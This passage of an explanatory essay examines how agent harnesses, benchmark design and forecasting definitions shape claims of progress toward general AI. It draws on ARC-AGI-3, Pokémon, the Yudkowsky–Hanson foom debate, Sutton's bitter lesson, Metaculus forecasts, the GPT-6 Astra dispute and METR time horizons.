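The scripted reset closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the improved general agent and the specialised harness. This is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that the model already had. Evidently, the model did not follow the rule reliably, or at the best time, when it was only instructed to.

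The advantage of the specialised harness fell from 18 points with the weakest set-up to 7 with the strongest. This could mean that better models need less help, as Rodionov had thought possible, but the stronger set-ups also had less room to improve. The specialised harness recovered 28% of the points that the general agent missed with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. By that measure, specialisation mattered more for the stronger model.

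The runs with better ARC-AGI-3 scores also used more computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised harness used more than four times as much computation as the improved general agent. Rodionov therefore can't say whether his changes helped the models use information better or just let them use more computation.

Rodionov's general agent also receives a description specific to ARC-AGI-3, which states that later levels usually build on earlier ones, that the same actions always produce the same results, and that animations are important evidence. He counts this text as part of the task because every agent he compares receives it. Under Chollet's rule, it would probably count as knowledge of the format. The description may be one reason why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.6% with this agent but 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, both on the public games. The agent could also run programs and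 look at images, and it had a different limit on the number of actions.

### How much depends on the model?

Exgentic (Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to each benchmark. Rodionov reports that, among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did. The design still made a considerable difference for any given model. Some agents failed by stopping too early, which a simple controller can help correct.

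Researchers can separate the two influences with a formula such as the one in *MedicalHarness* (2026). Leaving out the variation between repeated runs, the average score of model $m$ with harness $h$ is

$$\bar y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The *interaction*, $\gamma_{mh}$, is larger when a harness suits some models better than others. For example, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over the smaller Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, out of 15 customer-service tasks. The *harness share* is the part of total variation, measured in squared differences, that comes from $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

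In Rodionov's results at extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 52.4% with the improved general agent and 71.1% with the specialised harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% and 92.2%. Changing the model changed the score by an average of 23 points and changing the harness changed it by 17, which gives a harness share of 35%. Comparing GPT-5.5 at high effort with Sol at maximum effort, using the same two harnesses, reduces that share to 7%. The share depends on how different the chosen models are, so no single percentage describes how much harnesses matter in general.

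It also depends on which harnesses researchers compare. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, each with three harnesses, on 642 programming tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. All three harnesses were suitable for programming. They differed more in token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another.

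A less suitable harness can greatly lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a harness for software engineering, and 34% with a general one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. Choosing between good harnesses probably matters little for the score, while a poorly matched one can make a model score far below what it is capable of.

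Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the choice of harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a programming benchmark ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the scores range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey includes six harnesses for the older model and three for the newer ones, and fewer harnesses tend to produce a smaller range.

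*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that most harnesses appear in only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from the benchmark's, even with more data of the same kind. Studies such as Exgentic and Rodionov's avoid this problem by running the same agents on several benchmarks.

### Pokémon

Pokémon games are another popular test of language models. A player has to explore a large world and pursue goals for many hours. A harness can make this much easier if it reads the player's position from the game's memory, draws a map and calculates routes. A *vision-only* harness gives the model only images of the screen, so the model has to find its own way.

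OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness. According to Strands Agents, Anthropic reported the same for Claude Fable 5 and called the harness minimal. Yet Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%.

OpenAI used this contrast to argue that something was wrong with ARC Prize's harness. The harness is only part of the explanation, since Sol still scored below 40% on the public games after OpenAI changed the settings. Another likely reason is that FireRed has many published guides, from which a model may have learned where to go and how to win battles, while the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games have none. A minimal harness prevents developers from adding knowledge through the software, but the model may already have it from training.

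Continual Harness offers some evidence that a harness can transfer from Pokémon to other games. It repeatedly revises its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. Its developers used it on Pokémon Red and Emerald without hand-made tools, and later on ARC-AGI-3. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the harness scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $774, while Hermes, a general agent with the same model and the same connection to the games, scored 8.3% for $5,674. The best harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 scored far higher than either.

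### Three ways to judge a harness

These cases suggest three criteria for deciding whether a harness makes a result narrow: what its developers knew about the test, whether it works unchanged on other tasks, and whether the model could have built the harness. The table shows how they apply to six aids for ARC-AGI-3.

| Aid | Knowledge of the test | Useful elsewhere unchanged | Could the model have built it? |
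|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human moves | The solutions | No | Only after solving the games |
| Manuals from another model's games | These particular games | No | Only after playing the games |
| Rodionov's specialised harness | The format | Not tested | Probably, since it had the information and tools |
| Scripted resets | One rule of the format | No | Yes |
| Instruction to stop and report | Developed on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, on AGI Maze | Probably |
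| Retained reasoning and compaction | None needed | Yes, in ChatGPT and Codex | Partly, by taking notes |

The criterion *knowledge of the test* identifies extreme cases well. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that one model can teach another, but not that Gemini can learn an unfamiliar game by itself. For less extreme cases, the criterion is too strict. It would count against Rodionov's instruction because he developed it on ARC-AGI-3, even though it also helped in mazes. Outsiders also rarely know what a developer had seen of the test.

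*Transfer* is easier to check, as long as "unchanged" covers the prompts and descriptions as well as the code. Strands Agents says it used the same software as its customers, but its published code also includes parts written for ARC-AGI-3, such as a prompt that lists the game's actions. A harness also has to help with the new task. OpenClaw ran on ARC-AGI-3 after some adaptation, but scored only 5.2%. A good measure is therefore how much a harness improves a model's score on tasks that played no part in the harness's design.

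The ARC-AGI-3 contest comes close to such a test because it uses hidden games. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a light, general harness. The third-place developer had built extra software for comparing possible actions, but got his best score with it turned off. He also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones. These entries used small models, so larger ones might benefit from different harnesses.

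If the model could have built the harness itself, the developers saved it some work but added little ability. Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for 25 games in Strands Agents' test, and Astra wrote its own search and planning programs when it had the chance. But a model may not do what it could do in principle. GPT-5.6 Sol had the rule about resets and everything it needed to follow it, yet it did better when a script took over. The only way to find out whether a model would build its own aid is to remove the one supplied, leave the model its general tools, and see whether it makes a replacement.

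It also matters at what point the model builds the aid. A program it writes during its first attempt at a game is part of learning the game, but a manual from an earlier attempt gives it knowledge of the test, even if no person wrote any of it.

Transfer is the most useful of the three criteria because applying it doesn't require guessing what developers knew or what a model might have done. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores on the community leaderboard, including the three of 99% or more, come from the public games. Running the harnesses behind these scores unchanged on the semi-private games, and comparing the results with those of the same models using only general tools, would show how much of the harnesses' advantage remains on games their developers have not seen.

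## What a milestone shows about progress

When an AI system wins a contest or passes a benchmark, the result alone is little evidence that AI has become more general, though people often conclude that it has. Their conclusion assumes that the task requires general ability, that the system could not have succeeded with a method specific to that task, and that its success will carry over to other tasks. Each assumption needs its own kind of evidence.

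### From one success to general ability

The best evidence that a task requires general ability is that specialists have tried hard to solve it with narrow methods and failed. This evidence is provisional, since Deep Blue's team succeeded at chess with narrow methods after many others had failed. Some psychologists would deny that any task requires general ability. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

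To find out whether a system reached a milestone by a method specific to that task, an evaluator has to know what data the system was trained on, what its harness contains and how many times its developers attempted the task. Developers rarely publish all of this, so outsiders usually rely on indirect checks, such as removing the harness or changing the test's format.

The claim that success on one task will carry over to others is a prediction, so the evidence for it has to come from those other tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book about AI risk, illustrates this with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Both get to the hardware store, and Alice may get there faster, but the difference in what they have learned appears only when they have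 to drive somewhere new.

A forecasting contest shows how some of the three assumptions can hold without the others. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered many kinds of events, so a good score probably requires broad knowledge.

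The best systems are general language models with extra parts for forecasting. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled data. Most of the skill seems to come from the models, since general models without such additions are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, only about six months behind. It is less clear that the skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

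Bayes' rule shows how much a success should change someone's mind. If $G$ means that a system has general ability in some agreed sense, and $X$ means that it passes a test, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid X)}{P(\text{not }G\mid X)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(X\mid G)}{P(X\mid \text{not }G)}$$

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 20% chance of being general, and that a general system would pass the test 90% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the 20% to 69%. But if developers could have prepared a narrow system well enough to pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 27%. Most disputes about milestones are about how likely a system is to pass without general ability.

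### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play, without human games, and set off a well-known argument about what such a success implies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had been debating for years whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which they call "foom". Hanson thought progress towards broad ability would depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky put more weight on basic design, which he calls architecture.

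Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against the view that accumulated knowledge is the main barrier to rapid progress. The program used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and was superhuman after three days of self-play. He conceded that it was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he argued that its lack of generality strengthened the evidence, because even a program without whatever makes people so versatile did not need the specialised components.

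On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had already answered a similar argument about the earlier AlphaGo. He wrote that small teams sometimes make a big leap with one product, and that a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product. A system that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have a scope more like a nation's, and nations advance through many small innovations. In his reply on AlphaGo Zero, he added that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, but they solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools. Finding one more such tool is therefore little evidence that a few will be enough.

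Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of Go was not a barrier, and within months AlphaZero had extended the method to chess and shogi. But it did not extend to StarCraft II, where AlphaStar's training without human data produced a player weaker than the game's "very easy" opponent. Self-play also left KataGo with a blind spot that a human novice can learn to avoid, so some of the discarded human knowledge may have been worth keeping.

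Language models support parts of both views. Their basic training procedure is simple and serves many fields at once, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they also depend on an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have models of similar strength, which fits Hanson's view better. Hanson proposed assembling a data set of software projects to check whether innovations in AI are broader and come in larger jumps than those in other software. This would be better evidence than another game result because it wouldn't depend on a single example.

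### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, draws on a longer history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers tend to plan as if their computation were fixed, in which case building in knowledge gives the quickest improvement. But those gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper, and an approach based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one.

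Besides chess and Go, Sutton's examples include a 1970s speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models, which needed much more computation, and these won.

Researchers whose methods lost out to brute-force search in chess complained that it was "not a general strategy". Search later proved important in Go too, so the complaint was at least partly wrong. But Deep Blue is a mixed example of Sutton's lesson, because its victory depended on thousands of chess-specific features as well as massive search.

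The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learning systems still depend on human design, but in different places. People choose the network and the training procedure, and they label the examples. A convolutional network recognises an object anywhere in a picture because its designers built in that ability. Brooks calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand". He also objects to how much power computation uses: a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a human brain about 20.

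Sutton's essay had mentioned convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems still build in, so he and Brooks largely agree about the facts but disagree about how to count the human contribution. For judging generality, the most useful measure is how much work people have to redo for the next task. The same convolutional design works for photographs of cats, road signs and Atari screens, while a formula for king safety is useful only in chess. With labelled data sets, people have to label new examples for each task. By this measure, Brooks's point about data sets is stronger than his point about networks.

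Later research has mostly supported Sutton's view. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from a major computer vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed his principles. It also cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising training did better than those designed specifically for the field, across a variety of environments.

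The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where Sutton's lesson stops applying. He accepts that computation and general methods keep winning, but only on problems that are enough like search and learning, and nobody has identified the boundary. Sutton's own examples may help locate it. In each, a program can measure whether it is improving, because a game has a winner and a transcript or an image label is right or wrong. A general method's success on one such problem is a good reason to expect success on others. The lesson gives much less reason to expect success where nobody can score the attempts. It is also about methods, so it does not imply that any particular trained model is general.

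### Fixing the target in advance

One way to avoid arguing about a milestone afterwards is to define it beforehand. In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question about when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an earlier wording, sets four conditions:

- The system passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
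- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

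A "single unified software system" has to do all of this, and it must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for the separate tests. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

This clause rules out a chatbot connected to a separate Atari player, which would pass every test without being any more general than its parts. It still allows a single model that a developer trained on all four tasks. Such a model could play the game, solve the equations and talk about both, and still be of little use for a fifth task. The limits on SAT exams and hours of play help by restricting practice. A hundred hours is very little compared with the ten years of play that MuZero used for each Atari game. But there is no limit on the text used to train the model, which can include decades of writing about Montezuma's Revenge.

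Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a tally that Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026. By his count, GPT-4.5 had met the condition for the Turing test, GPT-3 for Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The tally was unofficial, and Metaculus leaves disputed cases to a vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The tally also combines three models, although the question requires a single model. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but outsiders would have trouble checking how many SAT exams it had trained on.

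The forecast date on Metaculus moved about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and July 2023, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). It has since moved later. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed May 2027, with half of the probability between December 2025 and May 2030. The same question (Anthony, 2020) showed October 2027 in October 2025, and the site's list of questions gave August 2028 in July 2026.

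| When people made the forecast | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years |

Language models improved enormously over these three years, yet forecasters kept placing the milestone about two years away. This is probably because AI companies have little reason to demonstrate a system playing an old video game under the exact conditions required, so forecasters are partly predicting when someone will try. If so, the forecast has become a poor measure of progress in AI.

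Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general" system. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, keeps the requirement of a single unified system. Its other requirements include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. In July 2026, the median date was October 2032.

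The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, instead defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median *superforecaster* (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2047. Different people answered the two surveys, but much of the gap of 15 years or more between their forecasts probably comes from the different definitions.

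Preparing a system for four known tests is much easier than preparing it for every office job, so meeting the institute's definition would be far better evidence that success carries over to other tasks. The definition is also much harder to check, since it requires a fair comparison with professionals in each occupation. Because it covers every occupation, a single difficult one could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over most of the others. These dates may also be too late because forecasters have underestimated progress before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little.

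### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse critics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine passes a test. A Metaculus question is a mild example of such redefinition. Its earlier wording called a system that passed the four tests "an artificial general intelligence", and its later title calls the system only "weakly general", although the conditions stayed the same.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus of shifting the debate from one standard for AGI to another. Marcus helped develop the definition based on ten human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. Forrester complains that he then turned to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, before the definition came out, so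 he did not invent harder tasks in response to new models. The complaint that he switches between two standards is fairer, because a model could meet one and fail the other.

Definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people dropped physical skills from common definitions once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

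Critics can answer that they change their minds because machines turn out to be able to pass the tests without the ability the tests were meant to measure. Chess is the standard example, and ARC-AGI-1 is a more recent one, since small networks trained only on its puzzles have reportedly scored well. Mitchell makes the same point about the SAT and the bar exam. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

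Revising a standard after a machine meets it is reasonable if the critic can show how the machine passed without the ability the standard was meant to test. Deep Blue's critics could point to its chips and its list of chess features. The fact that a machine has met a standard doesn't by itself show that meeting it required no intelligence.

Saying in advance what a pass would mean is even more convincing. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's success. However, Semafor reported in April 2026 that the foundation had presented the benchmark as a warning of when true AGI arrives, and that Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards it. These statements are compatible, because a high score can be a useful warning of AGI without proving that it has arrived. But since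 the benchmark had "AGI" in its name and was presented as a warning of AGI, a high score was bound to look like proof.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026).

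Huang has an interest because Nvidia's chips trained Astra, but his record is a better reason for doubt. TechSpot (2026) points out that earlier in the year he had already declared that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which later did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

What a milestone shows about progress toward general AI depends on how general AI is defined. Scientific American quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. GDPval, a test of workplace tasks, is relevant to that definition, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

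| Standard | What it requires | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result from OpenAI |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently | Efficient learning in the ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | Perhaps one or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tests with one system | Atari game reportedly outstanding before Astra's release |

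Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and probably an advance. He felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote such models in its notes on the games. His main question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best in fields where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work. ARC Prize has a similar reservation about its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

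Results on other tests are mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra made gains in many specialised fields, including mathematics and computer-aided design. But Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index. Astra fell in the company's ranking for workplace tasks, and did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

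These results are evidence that Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 did not come from a large gain in some ability that all tasks share. Astra may have become much better at working out rules by experiment, which matters in an unfamiliar game but perhaps not much in answering a customer's complaint. The results do not show that Astra is narrow, since Sol was already a broad model and Astra roughly matches it overall.

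### Time horizons outside software

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure that does not depend on passing a single test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR hires skilled people to find out how long most of its tasks take, then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

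$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and $\beta=0.6$, which is about the average, a model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even in these fields, a task's length only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

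METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other fields from nine existing benchmarks, with a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
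| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The method did not work for videos because models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. A question about an hour-long film may require only a few moments of it. The price of a freelance programming job was an equally poor predictor of whether a model could do it.

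The growth rates matter as much as the gaps. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, catching up with the present level in software would take about two years, which matches METR's estimate of the lag in computer use. At the self-driving rate of 20 months per doubling, it would take more than nine years.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is some evidence that the trend in software is not unique to that field. It is weaker evidence that models are becoming more general, because developers may have been improving performance in each field separately. The self-driving figures are for Tesla's software, which is a task-specific system rather than a general model.

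The estimates are also rough. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it had to assume that $\beta$ was 0.6, and some benchmarks had no measurements of human working time. The data for every field except self-driving came from benchmarks, which are easier to score and to train on than real work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, AI systems at the time could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, but they scored only a little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes.

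METR warns that even a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could do every job. Its tasks are self-contained, like work given to a new contractor, whereas an experienced employee draws on years of knowledge about a project. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success. When METR's researchers judged AI agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially, even though the tasks were still in software.
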